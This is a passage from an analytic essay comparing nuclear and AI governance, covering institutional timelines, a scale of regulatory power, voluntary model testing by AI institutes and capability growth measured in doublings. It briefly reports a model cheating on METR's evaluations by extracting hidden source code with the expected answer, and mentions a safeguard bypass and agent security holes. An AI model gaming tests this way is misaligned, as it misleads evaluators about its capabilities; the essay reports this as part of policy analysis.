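Roosevelt later reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials. His scientific adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about the bomb, while the politicians spent little time on it.

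The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had enough prestige to reach the two leaders anyway. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control, though he did not work out how such control would operate. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord credits Bohr with convincing Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe say only that the president appeared receptive, and that he and Churchill later worried that Bohr might leak secrets to the Soviet Union, whose spies were already collecting them.

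Bush had passed on the order not to discuss policy, but in September 1944 he and James Conant advised Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to share scientific knowledge of the atom with all countries and have an international organisation carry out inspections. The following May they warned the Interim Committee of an arms race. In June the committee asked four scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, whether a harmless demonstration of the bomb could persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly answered that it could not.

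Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. Their Franck Report of 11 June 1945 urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Otherwise, they argued, an arms race was bound to follow, and only international control could stop it. Szilard was one of the seven, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. On 17 July, the day after Trinity, he and 69 colleagues sent President Truman a petition. The petition went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

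These dissenters were unusual. The CERN Courier notes that many of the project's scientists had come to fear a post-war arms race, but few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to keep building the bomb.

### Whether the warnings had any effect

None of these efforts stopped or delayed the bombing. Ord concludes that the scientists foresaw the main issues and tried very hard, with some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that Szilard's secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. She also found no sign that the uranium committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

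The warnings did have effects on later institutions that are easier to trace. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's campaign, although it failed in 1939, created the first serious system for checking physics papers for security risks. Scientific journals took over the checking, then civilian officials, and by 1943 the army. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary. So the first lasting institution to come out of an early nuclear warning was a system of secrecy, which then kept the public and most of the scientists out of any discussion of control.

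The second effect was on UNAEC. In November 1945 Bush gave Byrnes a more detailed version of the ideas he and Conant had put to Stimson fourteen months earlier. Countries would first exchange scientific information and then accept UN inspection, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe show that the State Department based its proposal on this plan, and that Byrnes took the proposal to the Moscow conference, where the ministers agreed on a UN commission. The warnings produced no public institution before Hiroshima, but they gave Byrnes something to propose soon afterwards. UNAEC's creation five months after the bombing therefore depended partly on work that was already more than a year old.

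Szilard himself doubted that warnings would be enough. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the bomb, arguing that the public would not understand its power, or accept what peace required, unless somebody used it during the war. Eighteen months later he opposed using it on Japan, and the Department of Energy does not explain the change. His 1944 argument implies that governments will not build serious institutions until after a grave harm. AI is a partial counterexample, because governments founded the AI institutes before any such harm, but those institutes have none of the power that Szilard thought peace would require.

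### Objections to the start dates

The 85 months from fission to UNAEC reflect war and secrecy more than how quickly governments respond to a technology, so it is unfair to count the war years against nuclear governance. About 80 of those months came before Hiroshima, and for most of that time governments were hiding their nuclear programmes, so they could hardly have founded a public commission to control the weapon. Before the secrecy began, the *New York Times* wrote about the possibility of large fission explosions in April 1939. But Germany invaded Poland four months later, and it is hard to imagine the great powers negotiating over a speculative weapon at that point.

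The 2012 contest is a poor start event for a different reason. According to Ord, three physicists who heard about fission separately recognised the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. A program that labelled photographs gave officials no comparable warning, so the 133 months from 2012 to the founding of the British institute include years in which few governments had any reason to found one.

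AI may also have no single threshold to count from. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and AI Impacts, a research project that draws on Grace's study, notes that people probably expected the nuclear danger to strike fairly abruptly. AI could become dangerous in several ways at different times. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised a discussion among specialists who thought scores on standard tests were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI systems could automate much of research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. A system might do one of these things years before another. The participants also gave widely varying estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities, would arrive.

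RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI. If they do, a clock started at AI's equivalent of the Trinity nuclear test would start after the most dangerous years. That possibility is a good reason not to let the claim that AI has not yet had its Trinity settle the comparison, but it doesn't show that the clock should start with ChatGPT.

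Starting the clock at ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also creates a selection problem. The date seems natural largely because so much government activity followed it, so counting from there includes the busiest years and leaves out the quieter ones before. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019, 42 months before ChatGPT. Hatz notes that these drew on ideas about responsible innovation rather than on the nuclear precedent. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force 20 months after it. Counting only those 20 months makes the EU look about twice as fast as it was.

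Counting from Hiroshima is selective in the same way, because it leaves out Bohr's efforts, the Bush-Conant memorandum and the Interim Committee. An earlier start date would include them, but it would also include years when hardly anything could have happened. It is better to keep the date and list the earlier efforts beside it.

### A rule for matching

These objections suggest starting both clocks at the same kind of event, one that governments and the public could see at the time. Institutions created before that event should have negative times. Where AI has more than one plausible start event of that kind, a conclusion should count as firm only if it holds for all of them.

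Fission fails the test of visibility, because secrecy soon followed it. So does Trinity, which the American government kept secret until after Hiroshima. Grave harm fails because AI has no agreed date for it. That leaves public shock, which means counting from Hiroshima and ChatGPT after all, but with the earlier efforts included:

| Milestone | Months from Hiroshima | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
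| Earlier efforts | Bush-Conant memorandum, −10; Interim Committee at work, −2 | OECD principles, −42; AI Act proposed, −19 |
| First body announced | UNAEC, 4 | UK taskforce, 4 |
| First body founded | UNAEC, 5 | UK institute, 11 |
| Law | Atomic Energy Act, 11 | China's Interim Measures, 8; EU AI Act in force, 20 |
| Checks across many countries | IAEA, 143 | EU enforcement, 44 |

AI is well ahead on early efforts, which were public, unlike the secret American nuclear efforts of 1944 and 1945. Neither field is clearly ahead on first bodies or first laws. The six-month nuclear lead on bodies disappears if one counts the British taskforce as the first AI body, and the nine-month lead on laws disappears if one counts the Chinese rules as the first AI law.

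The only large gap is between the IAEA and EU enforcement. That gap remains in every other matched comparison in the first table. Even counting from the 2012 contest, the EU took 166 months to reach enforcement, compared with 223 months from the discovery of fission to the IAEA. But the EU could act without the United States or China, while the IAEA needed the consent of both superpowers.

AI governance arguably deserves credit for matching the nuclear record on how quickly the first bodies were set up, because the British government acted without an event like Hiroshima to prompt it. However, it also needed nobody else's consent.

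## Founding a body and giving it power

Once founded, however, the British institute needed a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) never had that problem, because it owned the plants. A founding date treats the two bodies as equals. A better comparison sorts them by what they can do, on six steps:

1. meet and issue declarations;
2. study the technology and publish findings;
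3. test a model or plant with the consent of whoever runs it;
4. compel information;
5. inspect, or require an audit;
6. license, stop or fine.

Bodies on the fourth step or higher have binding authority. The table puts each body on the highest step that the law at the time allowed it to reach.

| Body | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue | 1 | Governments exchange views and sign texts that no court enforces |
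| UNAEC | 2 | It studied schemes of control and could only recommend them |
| International AI Safety Report and UN scientific panel | 2 | Experts assess evidence but do not prescribe policy |
| UK and US institutes | 3 | Developers choose whether to hand over a model |
| IAEA | 5 | It inspects under agreements with states and leaves sanctions to the Security Council |
| AEC | 6 | It owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it |
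| NRC | 6 | It licenses civilian nuclear plants and can shut them down |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | 6 | It registers public AI services and can suspend them |
| California's attorney general | 6 | The office can seek fines from developers that break the state's disclosure law |
| EU AI Office | 6 | It can demand information, test models, fine providers and take a model off the market |
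| US Commerce Department | 6 | It can use export law to cut off a model's foreign users |

Bodies do not always take these steps in order. California can fine a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, but its law gives no official the right to test the model, so placing the state on the top step overstates its power. The scale also ignores how much a body oversees, so one that inspects a single reactor scores the same as one that inspects a thousand.

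### Months to each step

The lowest step needs only a meeting. Former IAEA official David Fischer (2007) traces the first public proposal of nuclear safeguards to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science once acceptable safeguards existed. The closest AI equivalent is the May 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima, which began talks on common principles for generative AI.

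The next table shows how many full months passed before the first meeting or listed body at each step. It counts only rules written for AI or nuclear technology.

| Step | Atomic energy | Months from Hiroshima | AI | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | Three-power declaration | 3 | G7 leaders | 5 |
| 2. Study | UNAEC | 5 | UK taskforce | 4 |
| 3. Test with consent | None | – | UK taskforce announced; permanent institute | 4; 11 |
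| 4. Compel information | AEC | 16 | Chinese regulator; US Commerce Department | 8; 11 |
| 5. Inspect or audit | AEC; IAEA | 16; 143 | Chinese regulator; EU AI Office | 8; 44 |
| 6. License, stop or fine | AEC | 16 | Chinese regulator; California; EU AI Office | 8; 37; 44 |

Roughly as one would expect, governance of the dangers of frontier AI filled the lower steps quickly and in many places, while the United States went almost straight to the top step with atomic energy. By November 2025, nine national governments had announced institutes without binding authority. The Atomic Energy Commission reached the top step within 17 months, whereas the EU's AI Office, which has the broadest powers over the most capable models, took 44 months.

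China doesn't fit this pattern. Its internet regulator reached the top step in half the time the AEC took, though its rules were aimed mainly at chatbot output. Italy's data protection authority moved even faster by using a privacy law that predated ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. A regulator that already has power can apply it to a new technology within months, but only against the harms its law covers.

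Although the AEC was in place after 16 months, it mostly governed itself until the 1954 act let it license private nuclear power. That was 108 months after Hiroshima, more than twice as long as the EU took with AI. Those months should not all be counted as delay, because there were no private operators to supervise until then. But AI regulators have to supervise private companies, and the nuclear record has no example of that being done quickly.

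### What a developer's consent covers

The British institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is part of a government department and has no law of its own. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that the government had promised to put it on a statutory footing a month before the renaming. The law's stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so even that law might have left it on the third step.

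Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI safety in November 2026, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs praise the institute's expertise but point out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

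The US institute has no statute either, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) dates the institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to early May 2026. These agreements give an idea of what developers accept. They let officials test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

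By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to fix a fault or delay a launch.

The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is for models with advanced hacking skills. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of a classified test (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. It did not publish the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

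Developers can also stop consenting to tests. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without letting the British institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from such tests. The institute's director told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, though OpenAI had let his staff test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

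Later that month the Trump administration asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute now seems to need the American government's consent as well as the developer's.

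### What the tests have changed

There is little independent evidence on how much these tests change the models companies release. Transformer looked at the safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards). The documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. Resources may explain part of the difference, since the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

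In September 2025 OpenAI said that the US institute had also found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day. But the companies wrote all these documents and decided what to include. Government testers seem to find real faults, and companies seem to repair some of them. It's much less clear whether a company has ever held back a model it wanted to sell because of a test. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

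When the American government did stop a frontier model, the institute played a minor part. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Amazon had reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models, and the company switched both off for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

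The US institute belongs to the same department and seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer found that the institute's results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, saw the affair as a sign that the country had no consistent rules for AI. Export law governs who may receive a technology, so the order gave other developers no safety standard to meet.

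### How the IAEA gained its reach

Defenders of weak institutions can reply that strong ones often begin weak, and the IAEA is their best example. President Eisenhower had wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to give the agency nuclear material from their stockpiles. The agency would store this material and distribute it for peaceful use. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that the plan had four main tasks. The most important was to shrink both stockpiles until neither side could win a war with a surprise attack. When the agency opened in 1957, none of the four seemed likely to be achieved soon.

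The IAEA also had almost nothing to inspect. Its first case, in 1959, involved about three tonnes of uranium for a single research reactor in Japan. Its first safeguards rules, issued in 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, about a thirtieth of that of a large modern power reactor. They applied only where a state had signed an agreement, and only for a fixed period. In 1962 the United States opened four of its own reactors so that the agency could try out its procedures.

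IAEA safeguards grew during the 1960s partly because the agency's board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and, by 1968, to plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel. The agency also took over checks from the United States and other exporters, which had sold reactors under agreements that let them check how the buyer used the equipment. According to an IAEA history, most agreements under the new rules transferred such checks to the agency. Much of its early authority therefore came from binding rights that exporters had already obtained.

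These agreements covered only the items they listed, so a government could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another that they had no right to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970, closed much of this gap. Member states without nuclear weapons had to submit all their fissile material to the agency's checks, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* explains. Under the standard agreement that the agency's board approved in 1971, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors compare its accounts with what they find. The treaty did not impose this duty on the five recognised nuclear powers.

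Comprehensive safeguards still depended heavily on honest declarations. Afina and Lewis judge the agency extraordinarily successful at detecting diversion, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. In 1997 the board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

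### Whether AI bodies will gain powers in the same way

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University uses this history to argue that an international AI agency could also start small. He proposed five stages in 2024. First, national institutes would test new models. Second, their network would pool methods and data. Third, governments would agree on standards at the AI summits. Fourth, they would check whether companies comply, and fifth, they would try out inspections of data centres. The first two stages have taken place in some form. The third has stalled because the Paris and New Delhi summits turned to other subjects.

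The IAEA also had advantages that the AI institutes lack. Its statute provided for inspection from the start, so it could grow by applying an existing power to more plants. Exporters could refuse to sell a reactor to a government that rejected inspectors. An AI institute has no statute and nothing to withhold from a developer that turns it away. Belfield proposes making access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. That might work, but the institutes don't control the chips, so a government with export controls would have to impose the condition.

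Using the IAEA as the example also creates a selection problem, since people cite it because it survived. Its history can show that a weak body may grow, but not how often this happens. UNAEC also began weak, but it gained no powers in six years and the General Assembly dissolved it.

Current proposals suggest that the powers may go to bodies other than the AI institutes. The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training and prohibit the release of a model. The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that a new regulator would enforce independent evaluation and prompt reporting of incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), but this is not yet law. In both plans the institute would supply expertise to the regulator. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in Congress in June came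 closer to the IAEA's path. It would have had the US institute license auditors, although companies could have ignored the auditors' advice.

British ministers have so far moved slowly. Narayan said in August that he would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. In October the government set out plans for stronger protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found "no new regulatory power" and no timetable in them, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for G20 leaders to agree in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks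 Near 'Tipping Point'*. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British regulator could keep those models off the British market but could not stop companies from training them abroad.

### What a count of bodies leaves out

Counting institutes can overstate how much oversight exists, because several of them do the same job. The British and American institutes test models from the same few companies, and the French one consists of four bodies that already existed. Some duplication is useful, since one team may notice what another has missed. But the nine institutes provide far fewer than nine independent checks, because they all depend on the same developers. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, it shut out every foreign institute.

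Lists of founding dates also include bodies that have closed or shrunk. The table above lists UNAEC at five months, although it has not existed since 1952. The US and British institutes each count as one body, but the US institute receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports. Lists of powers can likewise include ones that have ended. President Biden's reporting order, which put the Commerce Department on the fourth step, lasted less than fifteen months.

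The comparison would correct for this if it also listed, beside each founding date, how long a power lasted and whether anyone used it. The AEC used its powers from its first day and kept them for 28 years. The IAEA has been inspecting for more than 60 years. Among the AI bodies, China's regulator has the longest record of using its powers. The American controls on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days. The EU's AI Office has held its full powers for only four months and has so far used them only to demand information. That is too short a time to judge it, since the IAEA had not inspected any plants four months after its statute took effect.

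## Calendar years and growth in capability

On METR's recent tests, the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete has doubled roughly every four months, which is a short time for a regulator. Calendar years are a poor measure of such growth, because a technology can change a great deal in one year and hardly at all in another. The total explosive power of the American nuclear stockpile rose almost fivefold between 1947 and 1948 but fell slightly between 1957 and 1958, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). A treaty that came a year late would have missed more than two doublings if the delay began in 1947, but no growth if it began in 1957.

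### Counting doublings

The alternative is to count how often capability doubles before an institution acts. If C₀ is the capability at the start event and C₁ the capability when the institution acts, the number of doublings is

n = log₂(C₁ / C₀)

An eightfold rise is three doublings. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the number of doublings is also n = t / T, where t is the elapsed time and T is the doubling time. This formula needs no measurement at the end date, but it gives the wrong answer if growth speeds up or slows down.

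Both formulas need a measure with meaningful ratios, which METR's "expenditure horizon" does not always provide. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values between $0 and $3,300 for six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and growth from $0 can't be expressed as a ratio or a number of doublings.

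### Eight doublings in three years

METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, against the human time, t:

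p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

The constants a and b differ from model to model. The curve passes 50 per cent at t = 2^(a/b), which is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the estimates METR (2026) published in January, which used an enlarged set of tasks. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. The horizon had therefore grown by a factor of at least 274. That is about eight doublings in roughly three years, or one every four and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with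 signs of a faster pace from 2024.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. METR's January estimates covered only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The GPT-4 figure predates the correction, while the Mythos figure came after it. This mismatch matters little, because a 20 per cent error shifts the count by only a third of a doubling.

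Noise in the measurements matters more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That is between 6.4 and 10.1 doublings since GPT-4. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures to show where its limit is. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so the figure for Mythos is right at the limit of what they can reliably measure.

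The starting value is also open to dispute. Lee gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Going from 30 seconds to 16 hours takes almost eleven doublings, nearly three of which happened in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. But METR left GPT-3.5 out of its January estimates because testing it would have required changing the software that lets a model use tools, so GPT-4 is the safer starting point.

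Later models have been harder to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. On 20 November METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of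 AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Eight doublings is therefore an estimate for spring 2026, uncertain by about two either way, and the count has probably risen since.

### Two other measures of AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scored GPT-4 at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The index works rather like an IQ scale, and equal steps on it stand for equal multiples of capability, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points went with one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. At that rate, the 41 points between GPT-4 and Astra amount to about eight doublings in three and a half years,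 or one every five months. This is only partly an independent check, since the conversion rate comes from METR's results.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is easier to define. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year for frontier models, or doubling every five to six months. But compute is only one input to capability. Doubling it doesn't necessarily double what a model can do, and better algorithms can improve a model without more compute.

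METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found evidence that capability growth had recently sped up without a matching change in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

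There are good reasons to be cautious about the apparent acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, as METR acknowledged, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. But if the acceleration is real and spreads to the whole field, capability will grow more during every delay. The EU took 26 months to get from final approval of its AI Act to enforcement, which is about six doublings at the pace since GPT-4. If the doubling time fell by half, the same 26 months would contain nearly twelve.

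### Does the time horizon describe real work?

Many critics object to the level of METR's figures. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The success rate does matter, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR concedes some of this, saying that its tasks are self-contained and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of somebody who already knows the project.

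These objections weaken a count of doublings less than they weaken a claim about what AI can do today. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, the ratio between a later horizon and an earlier one would still be correct. METR also finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent success. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which looked at self-driving and computer use among others, found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels.

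Naam's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the rate of growth. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes real research tasks inside the companies. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant ratio would leave the number of doublings unchanged, but Naam finds that the task length measured inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

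If he is right, AI's usefulness in real research has doubled fewer times than its test scores, and regulators are not as far behind as the scores suggest. OpenAI's series began only in January 2026, so it can't establish what happened in the three years before that. But it suggests that eight doublings is closer to an upper limit for real work than a central estimate.

### The bomb after 1945

According to American figures, nuclear weapons kept developing while governments caught up, though people who contrast slow nuclear diplomacy with fast AI often picture the bomb as a finished invention.

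The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, had a yield of 21 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000). On 1 November 1952 the United States tested Mike, its first full-scale hydrogen device, which had a yield of 10.4 megatons. That was 495 times Trinity's yield, or nine doublings in seven years and three months. The largest test before Mike, in May 1951, had a yield of 225 kilotons, so more than five of the nine doublings came in the last eighteen months. Mike was a laboratory device weighing more than 70 tonnes, too heavy for any bomber to carry. By 1954 the United States was testing hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver.

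The stockpile also grew, from 9 weapons in 1946 to 5,543 in 1957 according to the Department of Energy's series. That is 9.3 doublings, or one every fourteen months. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives somewhat higher numbers, 11 and 6,444, but almost the same growth. Total explosive power increased faster, from 0.18 megatons to 17,546, because individual weapons were also becoming more powerful. That is 16.6 doublings, or one every eight months.

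The explosive yield of the American nuclear stockpile grew fastest while governments were designing the IAEA. It was 73 megatons in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed the agency, and 9,189 in 1956, when governments approved its statute. That is seven doublings in three years, or one every five months, which is close to METR's doubling time for AI since 2023. UNAEC had already fallen behind in the same way. The number of American weapons rose from 9 to 438 during the six years it formally existed.

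### What a doubling is worth

Yield measures the best single device, so it is the closest nuclear counterpart to the time horizon of the best single AI model. That time horizon has been doubling about twice as fast as yield did between Trinity and Mike. The number of warheads measures how much a country has built, which depends on budgets and factories as well as science. Its AI counterpart would be something like the number of copies of a model that companies can run at once.

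A doubling also doesn't necessarily double the danger. The radius at which a nuclear blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the destroyed area grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Mike was 495 times as powerful as Trinity but could flatten only about 63 times the area, so the yield doubled about nine times while the area doubled about six times. We have no such formula for AI. A model that goes from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks may be hardly more dangerous, or it may have become able to carry out a whole cyberattack without help. Doublings are least meaningful when they start from a tiny base. The American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to nine in 1946, which is more than two doublings, while the 1,851 weapons added between 1956 and 1957 amount to little more than half a doubling.

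Destructive power eventually stops being worth increasing. American megatonnage peaked in 1960 at about 20,500, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) dates the largest number of warheads, 31,255, to 1967. By 1972 the stockpile contained fewer megatons than in 1956, though no treaty had required the reduction. Once a country could destroy every important target, bigger bombs added little, and the armed forces preferred smaller warheads on missiles. METR's measure has also reached a ceiling, but only because its tasks became too easy, so the ceiling isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving.

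The comparison also depends on what an institution is meant to control. The IAEA's inspectors check whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting nuclear material, so the growth of the American arsenal did not make their work harder. The number of countries with reactors is a better measure of their task. The agency was early by that measure, because its first case, two years after it opened, was a single research reactor in Japan.

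### Rules that keep up, and tests that don't

A law can keep covering a technology as it advances if the law's terms don't depend on how powerful the technology is. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it, so Congress did not need a new law to put the hydrogen bomb under the Atomic Energy Commission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons of any size.

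Some AI rules work in a similar way. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations brings more models under the Act's stricter duties each year without any change to its text, because training runs keep growing. California requires companies to maintain and publish their own risk frameworks, whatever their models can do. For rules like these, a count of doublings overstates how outdated the law is. A compute threshold can still miss a dangerous model if better algorithms let a company build one with less computing power than the law specifies. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed using the "perplexity" of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text before they are trained for use, as a guide to pacing development. Perplexity would track capability more closely than compute does, although it depends on figures from inside the company.

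Tests become outdated much faster, because officials learn little from a test once every new model passes it. METR is a small organisation that needs no parliament's approval, and it usually completes an evaluation in a week or two. Yet after it warned in May 2026 that Mythos had reached the limit of its tasks, more than six months (longer than one doubling period) passed before results on longer tasks were published. A government institute that has to clear its tests with a ministry or negotiate them with foreign partners is unlikely to be faster.

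### Laws, inspections and limits in doublings

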